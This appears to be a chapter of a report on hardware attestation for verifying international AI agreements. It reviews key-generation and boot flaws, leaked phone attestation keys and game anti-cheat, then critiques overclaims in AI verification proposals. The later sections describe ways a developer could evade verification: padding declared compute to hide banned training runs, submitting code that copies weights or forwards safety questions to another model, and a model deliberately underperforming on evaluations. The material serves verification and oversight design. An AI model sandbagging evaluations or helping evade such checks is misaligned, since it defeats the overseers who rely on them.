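In October 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in RSA key-generation software from Infineon, a large maker of TPMs and smart cards. The software chose secret primes from a small set with a recognisable structure. Anyone could tell from a public key whether it was affected, and could then work out the private key with far less computation than for a normal key. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, or 51 days on 1,000 cores. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards.

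The affected chips were genuine, and many had passed official security evaluations. An attestation key generated by such a TPM would have had a valid certificate and never left the chip, yet an attacker could have calculated it and signed false boot records on another computer. Infineon's update fixed how the chips generated keys, but owners still had to replace existing keys.

For an AI agreement, this makes the similarity of the servers, otherwise an advantage, a weakness, since one flaw could affect all of them on the same day. The agreement should specify how and how quickly A will replace the keys in every server, and who will watch. Keeping some machines from another manufacturer at a guarded site also helps, because B can then still recompute samples of A's work during the replacement.

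### Signed programs that nobody could withdraw

Secure Boot is a PC feature that runs only boot programs with a trusted signature, usually one that traces back to Microsoft. It can still run a program with a newly discovered security hole, because the program's signature is still valid.

BootHole, disclosed in July 2020, was a vulnerability in GRUB, the boot loader that most Linux systems use. Revoking the affected programs meant adding about 150 hashes and three certificates to each PC's list of revoked software. These took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that PCs typically set aside for the list, leaving room for only two more revocations of that size. Red Hat's repaired boot programs also left some machines unable to start. Linux developers later gave boot programs generation numbers, so that one entry could revoke every older version, much as a minimum security version number does for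 enclave firmware.

BlackLotus, malware that the security company ESET analysed in March 2023, bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 PCs. It used an old, vulnerable version of a boot program. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but the old version was not yet on the revocation list. Microsoft released a revocation in May 2023 but left it off by default, because PCs that applied it could no longer start from older installation and recovery disks.

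One TPM register records whether Secure Boot is on and which keys the PC trusts or rejects. A verifier that checked only for Secure Boot and the usual keys would have passed a PC running the old boot program. To catch it, the verifier would have had to check the program's own hash or the age of the revocation list.

B can reject old software more easily than Microsoft can. A PC may stop working when its firmware revokes a boot program, but if B removes a version from its list, A's server keeps running and only its reports stop counting. B faces the same pressure to be lenient, however, if failed attestation has legal consequences. Suppose A has 1,250 servers and can restart 50 a day without disrupting its business. Updating them all takes 25 days, and a shorter deadline would either put A in breach or lead B to grant exceptions. The agreement should set the update period in advance, and B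 should treat reports from servers awaiting the update as weak evidence.

### Privacy, and keys that many devices share

Each TPM has one permanent key. If it signed every attestation with that key, two websites could compare records and recognise the same computer. The standard originally had the TPM create a separate key for each service, and an independent authority confirm that each key came from a genuine TPM. As of 2013, Garrett found no trusted public authority of this kind. Such an authority would have been an attractive target, because whoever broke into it could forge attestations and trace users.

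The 2003 version of the TPM standard added Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a computer use any number of pseudonyms without such an authority. The verifier learns that a genuine TPM signed, but not which one. This protects the user's privacy but also makes the cuckoo attack easier, because the verifier can't require a signature from a particular chip.

Android phones handle privacy differently. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that manufacturers put the same attestation key in a large group of phones so that the key can't identify any one of them. Some manufacturers have failed to protect these keys, and people trade copies online. If 100,000 phones share a key and someone copies it, Google can either leave the copy working or revoke the key, which would make all 100,000 phones fail attestation.

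Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says that Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, but can take longer, depending partly on how many devices would be affected. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) reports that leaked keys were still passing as genuine in August 2026, and that Licel detects misused keys an average of two months before Google revokes them. Licel sells this detection service, so the two months may be overstated, but Google's own policy implies some delay.

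Google is now replacing factory keys with short-lived certificates that phones receive over the internet, based on a public key collected at the factory. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method, and Google can revoke a single phone's certificate. Since 10 April 2026, phones using the new method have attested under a new root certificate, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* Older phones can't change their factory keys, so verifiers must also accept the old root while those phones remain in use.

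AI servers don't need to share keys for privacy, because B knows whose servers they are. An agreement should therefore require a separate key for each chip. B's list of known chips also allows pinning, in which a verifier accepts only a key it has already recorded for that device. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* mentions this approach for phones.

The verifier's own software also goes out of date. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) studied 6,281 Android apps that use Play Integrity, Google's current attestation service for apps. In most cases, third-party code inside the app made the request. The study also found that many government apps still refer to SafetyNet, which Play Integrity replaced. An inspectorate would need staff and money every year to keep its checking service current, even in years without a dispute.

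### Games that require attestation

Some computer game companies have brought back attestation between strangers by requiring it to keep cheaters out. In August 2025, Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* told Call of Duty players that a TPM can prove a PC is in a "known and trusted state". The game sends the evidence to Microsoft's checking service, so a cheat program on the PC can't simply report that all is well. GamesBeat's *Activision says its anti-cheat worked for Call of Duty* went further, saying this ensures the protections "cannot be bypassed or spoofed".

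In 2026, claims spread online that players could bypass the checks. According to Techopedia, Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability. Other companies have followed Activision's lead. Kicevski (2026) reported in *Battlefield 6 Will Tighten Anti-Cheat Rules for Season 4* that strict TPM enforcement would begin on 28 August, and Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) announced a new Linux system in October. A day later, Garrett (2026) concluded in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable* that attestation on PCs doesn't work well where nobody can tie a particular TPM to a particular machine, which is the case almost everywhere outside companies.

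These games avoid the problem of lists by requiring very little. Activision tells players they need a working TPM and Secure Boot, which is close to the property-based attestation of 2004, with Microsoft as the third party. The result is weak evidence of a "trusted state", because a PC can have Secure Boot on and still run a cheat.

Honest players also fail attestation. According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), some versions of AMD's TPM software return an error during the check, and only a firmware update fixes it. From June 2026, players who fail can join only a few game modes, and one failing PC excludes everyone in its group from the other modes. This penalty is sensible for a check that can be wrong, since it limits the harm without declaring the player a cheat.

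B will need something similar. If A's 1,250 servers each attest every hour and one report in 1,000 fails because of a fault, B will see about 30 innocent failures a day. If B investigates none of them, A can pass off deliberate failures as faults, but if B treats each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. B could require a failed server to pass again within an hour, discount its work in the meantime, and investigate any server that fails more often than the others.

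### When the opponent is a state

Game companies and Google face opponents who sell what they find. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* describes a study of 80 websites that sell cheats, many by subscription. These sellers have to advertise, so defenders can buy the cheats and study them. Google finds leaked phone keys partly because they appear on public websites. If A stole a key from one of its own servers, or received one from its country's intelligence service, it would use the key secretly.

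| | PCs and phones | AI servers under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Enormous numbers, in countless configurations | A few thousand, perhaps of one or two models |
| Who chooses the software | Each owner | Both sides, in advance |
| Whether the verifier can visit | No | Yes, if the agreement allows it |
| Opponent | Cheat sellers, fraudsters, hobbyists | A company, perhaps with a state's help |
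| How a stolen key comes to light | It goes on sale, or appears on many devices | Perhaps never |
| Cost of one missed cheat | A spoiled match or a fraudulent account | A false result about a dangerous model |

The last two rows matter most. A game company can accept a check that stops 99% of cheaters, because the remaining 1% spoil only a few matches. But A needs to defeat the check on only one server to produce a false score, and can wait years for a suitable flaw. A good record in games or on phones would therefore give B little evidence of how attestation would fare against A.

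States have buying power that PC users never had. According to Unmitigated Risk, standards for publishing signed reference values already exist, but most manufacturers don't publish them, and as of April 2026 no service offered them at scale. In a 2025 survey that Unmitigated Risk cites, 84% of organisations called checking attestations their biggest challenge with confidential computing. Governments that buy thousands of AI servers, or license their sale, could require signed values for every firmware release as a condition of purchase. B would then not have to build its reference values from A's own machines, which might already be altered when B first measures them.

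## Reading a verification proposal for overclaims

A and B would need their governments' approval before any test, and the officials deciding would probably read published proposals for verifying AI agreements. Most of these proposals contain a sentence on what attestation proves, which often overstates what a signed report can support. The qualification that would correct it may be many pages away.

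### Checking one sentence

1. Find the sentence that states what attestation gives the verifier. Words to search for include "prove", "ensure", "certain", "integrity" and "tamper-proof". Note whether it describes chips on sale or hardware that somebody proposes to build.
2. Name the links it covers, using the eight things that must be true for the 71% to count.
3. Ask who hosts the machine.
4. List the evidence still missing, then look for it in the rest of the text. If the authors ask for it elsewhere, the sentence is only loosely worded. If they don't, the proposal has a gap.

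*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), an article for the national security site Lawfare, is a convenient test case because it also calls the two parties A and B. Harack describes techniques that let A run code on private data and show B only the result. With these, Harack writes, "B can be certain that the correct code was run" on the right data and gave a valid result.

That sentence makes a claim about almost every link. "Correct code" requires a matching launch measurement and no interference after launch. "Valid" requires correct arithmetic, and "certain" requires a sound chip, a secret signing key and firmware without vulnerabilities. In Harack's example, a treaty under which the United States and China check each other, the host would be the party under inspection. A report from A's own server would give B no evidence about the arithmetic, the custody of the server or the chip's design.

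Later in the article, Harack supplies much of what is missing. A data centre that both sides oversee would check A's data against hashes recorded during the original computation. Harack also warns that the designers of confidential computing did not have great powers in mind, and that it might be "foolhardy" to bet against the United States or China breaking it. So "certain" is loose wording, and a negotiator who quoted only the sentence containing it would misrepresent the article.

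The sentence also describes a whole family of techniques. A cryptographic proof of computation would support more of it than an attestation report can, though such proofs are still far too slow for large models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise uses "confidential computing" for both the existing industry standard and any technology that could do a similar job. A reader has to check which of the two a claim is about before applying it to A's server.

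A demonstration can also be used to support too broad a claim. Harack cites one by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. Harack concludes that regulators could apply the approach at scale today. The demonstration is good evidence that the procedure works between partners, but it did not test a dishonest host, because none of them was trying to cheat.

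### "Running" when the chip measured loading

Harack, Trager and colleagues write that hardware and cryptography can "prove that the code running on a system" is free of tampering. A launch measurement supports only the weaker claim that the machine loaded that code.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, make both claims in one sentence. They write that the hardware signs a measurement of "the software loaded at launch", so that a remote party can "verify what is running before trusting it". The first claim is accurate. The second is nearly right for a customer who checks a minute after launch, but becomes less accurate with every hour of B's 40-hour test.

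Ansari's September taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use makes a similar mistake. It correctly defines an attested enclave as one that attests to its initial state, but wrongly adds "the code it is running".

The Oxford report proposes liveness pings to cover part of the time after launch. The verifier sends a chip a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, and the chip uses its secret key to answer. If A had to switch the server off for several minutes to add a device, B would notice the missing answers. Harack and colleagues caution that A must not have copied the key, since a copy could answer from another machine, and that AI chips often fail, so a missing answer isn't reliable evidence of tampering. Pings also give B no information about the software in memory, so B would still need the lock on new code and the hourly reports.

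In a treaty text, "the code that the machine loaded at 09:00 on Monday" is safer than "the code running on the machine", because stating the time makes the remaining 40 hours hard to overlook.

### "Correct" when the chip only signed

Ansari's definition also says the enclave attests "the integrity of the computation it performs". In computer security, integrity means that nobody made an unauthorised change. Policy readers may take it to mean that the answer is correct, but no field in the attestation report covers correctness.

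*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND working paper that proposes six layers of verification, says confidential computing is intended to ensure that a program is "executed faithfully and without leaks", but a few lines later gives "reasons to expect current implementations to be hackable". It lists six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips, including suppliers and operators that the verifier doesn't trust. It also reports that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

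Its appendices show how an entirely accurate certificate can still mislead. A could submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data file instead of training them. The enclave would correctly sign the hashes of the program, the data and the resulting weights, and a rerun would reproduce the same weights. A could also submit code that forwards safety questions to a safer model.

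The paper separates two properties of a declaration. It is faithful if running the declared work gives the declared result, and unique if the party making it could not in practice have produced a faithful declaration without doing that work. Rerunning a sample of the work tests whether the declaration is faithful, but showing that it is unique takes further constraints, such as starting weights and a data order chosen by a verifiably random process. The paper describes these defences as heuristics that a new attack might evade.

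B is better protected than an inspector of training runs, because both sides agreed on the test program and B has read it. The safe wording for B is that the agreed program "reported" 71%.

### "This model" and the deployed model

Harack writes that customers "could know precisely which model is interacting with them". Ammann and Dalrymple make a related claim in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They propose adding hardware to AI chips that could attest that a model "has successfully passed an evaluation".

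As in Attestable Audits, both claims need a second hash to compare with the first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, correctly frames the question as "Is model *X* the same as model *Y*?" The paper describes hashing "the computation" but explains in brackets that this means the code and weights. This is accurate because the enclave hashes files, not the calculations done with them.

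*Mechanisms* also includes an easily overlooked requirement that the verifier must know about every running copy of a model to oversee its use. The paper suggests keeping the weights inside one data centre with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from taking them out. In November 2024, it estimated that attested comparisons were one to four years away and expressed doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

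The word "passed" also leaves out how many times the developer ran the evaluation and whether the test measured the right thing. Ammann and Dalrymple point out that an evaluator today can't be confident that nobody changed the model after it passed. *Mechanisms* warns that developers may deliberately make a model underperform, or that the model may do so itself. If B is testing for a dangerous ability, a score of 71% is evidence that the tested file can do at least about that well, but not that it can't do better.

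### "Tamper-proof" when the host has the machine

Asad and Grunseid write that the hypervisor, the operating system, another customer, or "someone with physical access" could read a model's data on an ordinary server. They say confidential computing "closes this gap", so that the operator can run the work without being able to read or alter it. Their paper dates from June 2026, about eight months after Intel and AMD repeated that such physical attacks fall outside what they defend against. They do state that the paper "does not audit any security property" and takes the guarantee as given. A reader can therefore rely on its speed measurements, but not on its description of the protection.

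Ammann and Dalrymple go further. Their proposed chips would sit in a "tamper-proof enclosure", and safeguards on exported chips would remain uncompromised "regardless of where or how the model is used". The host of an exported chip is a foreign customer with years of private access to the hardware, which is the hardest case for any enclosure. In the technical part of the essay, they claim only that the enclosure would be "extremely difficult to compromise". Nobody has built this hardware yet. They propose a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a prototype, and say that today's AI hardware and software provide no trustworthy verification of this kind.

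Other authors choose their words more carefully. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, argues that the right standard is tamper-evident hardware, meaning that inspectors can see if someone has interfered with it. Nuclear inspectors work to a comparable standard. According to the RAND paper, hardware that is tamper-evident but not tamper-proof also needs random inspections, since somebody has to look for the evidence. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. B can check whether these conditions are met, but a claim that the hardware is "tamper-proof" could lead B to stop checking.

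Ratings can also be overclaims. In a September taxonomy, Ansari rates attested enclaves "adequate" against a medium-capability deployer, meaning a company that runs a model for others. This looks too generous for a deployer that owns its servers, given how cheaply the TEE.fail team extracted signing keys. Ansari lowers the rating to "partial" against a state-level deployer because a state could compromise the manufacturer's keys or its attestation infrastructure. A state-level deployer wouldn't need to do either, because it could attack the key in its own server.

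The same paper rates 15 of its 20 mechanisms "currently deployable" and finds none of them adequate against a state-level deployer. The two findings are consistent because "deployable" only means that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. Quoting the first finding without that definition would mislead a government.

### "No violation" from declared machines only

Proposals often promise evidence that something did not happen. Ansari's April taxonomy suggests an enclave might let a developer show that it did not train on a prohibited dataset or exceed a limit on training compute. Ammann and Dalrymple want users to be able to "prove no misuse". Harack suggests a state could show that it is not building a superintelligence.

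An attestation report can support a narrow version of the claim about data, that one training program on one set of machines read only files with the listed hashes. B would still need to know what those files contained and where the starting weights came from, since A could have trained those weights on the prohibited data beforehand. A claim about everything A does also needs evidence about machines that sent no report.

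The RAND paper handles this well by separating the task of checking that declared work complies with the rules from the task of checking that there is no undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centres. Attestation mainly helps with the first. For the second, the paper also relies on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, none of which requires a trustworthy chip. Harack and colleagues limit their claim to computations "within a designated portion of their infrastructure", and they judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

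A can hide work even in known data centres by exaggerating how much computing its declared jobs used. Suppose again that A's 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in a month and A declares 6.9 million. The remaining 300,000 are too few for a banned run that needs a million. But if A has inflated every job by 15%, the declared work actually took 6.0 million GPU-hours, which leaves 1.2 million for the banned run.

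A could do this by claiming that it ran a job more often than it did, or by submitting code full of calculations that its chips skipped. B would struggle to distinguish padding from honest work, since training often repeats calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms* gives the example of a run whose chips perform 1.5 times as many operations as the developer reports. The RAND paper suggests searching for near-duplicate jobs and using software to look for unused calculations. It calls padded code the hardest of these tricks to counter.

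### Claims that are too weak

Some texts underrate attestation, usually because their sources are old. Ansari's April taxonomy states that GPU confidential computing does "not yet support multi-GPU workloads" and concludes that enclaves suit small tasks on a single GPU. The statement about multi-GPU support comes from a 2024 report, which also said that NVIDIA had suggested adding it in its next generation. *Mechanisms* made the same point about the H100 in November 2024.

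The statement was out of date by April 2026. Harack and colleagues noted in 2025 that NVIDIA was advertising confidential computing across large clusters of its Blackwell chips. Asad and Grunseid then tested it on eight B200 GPUs with encrypted links between them and found a small slowdown that grew with traffic on those links.

If a negotiator had relied on the April text, A could have refused B's eight-GPU test as technically impossible. But the correction applies only within one server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally harder to protect. So Ansari's doubt about attesting a whole frontier training run, which may use thousands of GPUs, is still reasonable.

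The April taxonomy also treats AMD's SEV-SNP as less relevant to governing advanced AI, because its attestation covers mainly the CPU. But NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on a CPU enclave, and SEV-SNP is one of the few that NVIDIA accepts.

The same paper's older claim that inspectors could not check a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data is also weaker now, because the Attestable Audits prototype tested a small model while keeping the weights and the questions private. To catch such errors, B should look up the date of the source behind any claim that something is impossible, then check the manufacturer's current documentation.

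### The claims beside the evidence

The middle column assumes that the chip's key is secret and its measurements are true. If B doubts either assumption, B also can't rely on the entries in that column.

| Claim | What a valid report shows | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The code running on the system is untampered (Harack and colleagues) | The machine loaded files with the expected hashes | A lock on new code, repeated attestation, and a review of the code for bugs |
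| The correct code ran on the correct data, with a valid result (Harack) | The agreed program reported this result for files with these hashes | A rerun of random samples elsewhere, and a second marking program |
| A model passed an evaluation (Ammann and Dalrymple) | One run on one weight file gave a passing score | The number of runs, the quality of the test, and a check for deliberate underperformance |
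| Customers know which model is answering (Harack) | This server loaded a file with this hash | The hash from the test, the same prompt and filters, and customer software that rejects other hashes |
| The operator can't read or alter the work (Asad and Grunseid) | Confidential mode was on, with these firmware versions | Joint guards, and joint control of the BIOS and hypervisor |
| The developer did not train on a prohibited dataset (Ansari, April) | One training program read only the listed files | A search of those files, the history of the starting weights, and a check for undeclared runs |
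| A state is not building a superintelligence (Harack) | Nothing about machines that sent no report | Chip counts, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence |
| Enclaves don't work across several GPUs (Ansari, April) | Eight GPUs on one server each signed a report | For larger runs, tests of encrypted traffic between servers |

### A statement that B could sign

A would probably like to announce that attestation proves its model scored 71% on B's test. Suppose that B followed its schedule of hourly reports but had no guards at the site and has not yet recomputed any answers. It could sign this instead:

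> Between 09:00 on Monday and 01:00 on Wednesday, B received 41 CPU reports and 328 GPU reports from a server that A operates. The signatures trace back to the manufacturers' certificates, and every report matches a random number that B had just sent. The reports also match the software image that B built from the agreed source code and the firmware versions that B accepted on those dates. That software reported that a model whose weight files have the hash W answered 710 of B's 1,000 questions correctly. B has not checked the GPUs' calculations or established that A's signing keys remained secret, that the chips' measurements were true, or that the chips match their designs. B does not know whether A uses these weights elsewhere or has a more capable model.

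The revised statement refers to a file with a particular hash instead of "A's model", and to a score the software reported instead of "scored". The firmware sentence has a date because the manufacturer may announce a flaw in those versions the following month. B would then have to reconsider the statement, but it would not have signed anything false.

B can strengthen the statement as it collects more evidence. If a machine at a neutral site reproduces ten answers that B picked at random, B can say so and delete the sentence about the GPUs' calculations. If guards from both sides had watched the server since its factory reset and controlled its administration, B could describe that arrangement and limit its doubts about the keys and measurements to what happened before the guards began watching. If A's customer servers attest the hash W to every user, with the same prompt and filters as in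 the test, B could replace "a model" with "the model that A serves to its customers". B would still have to keep the second half of the final sentence, about a more capable model.
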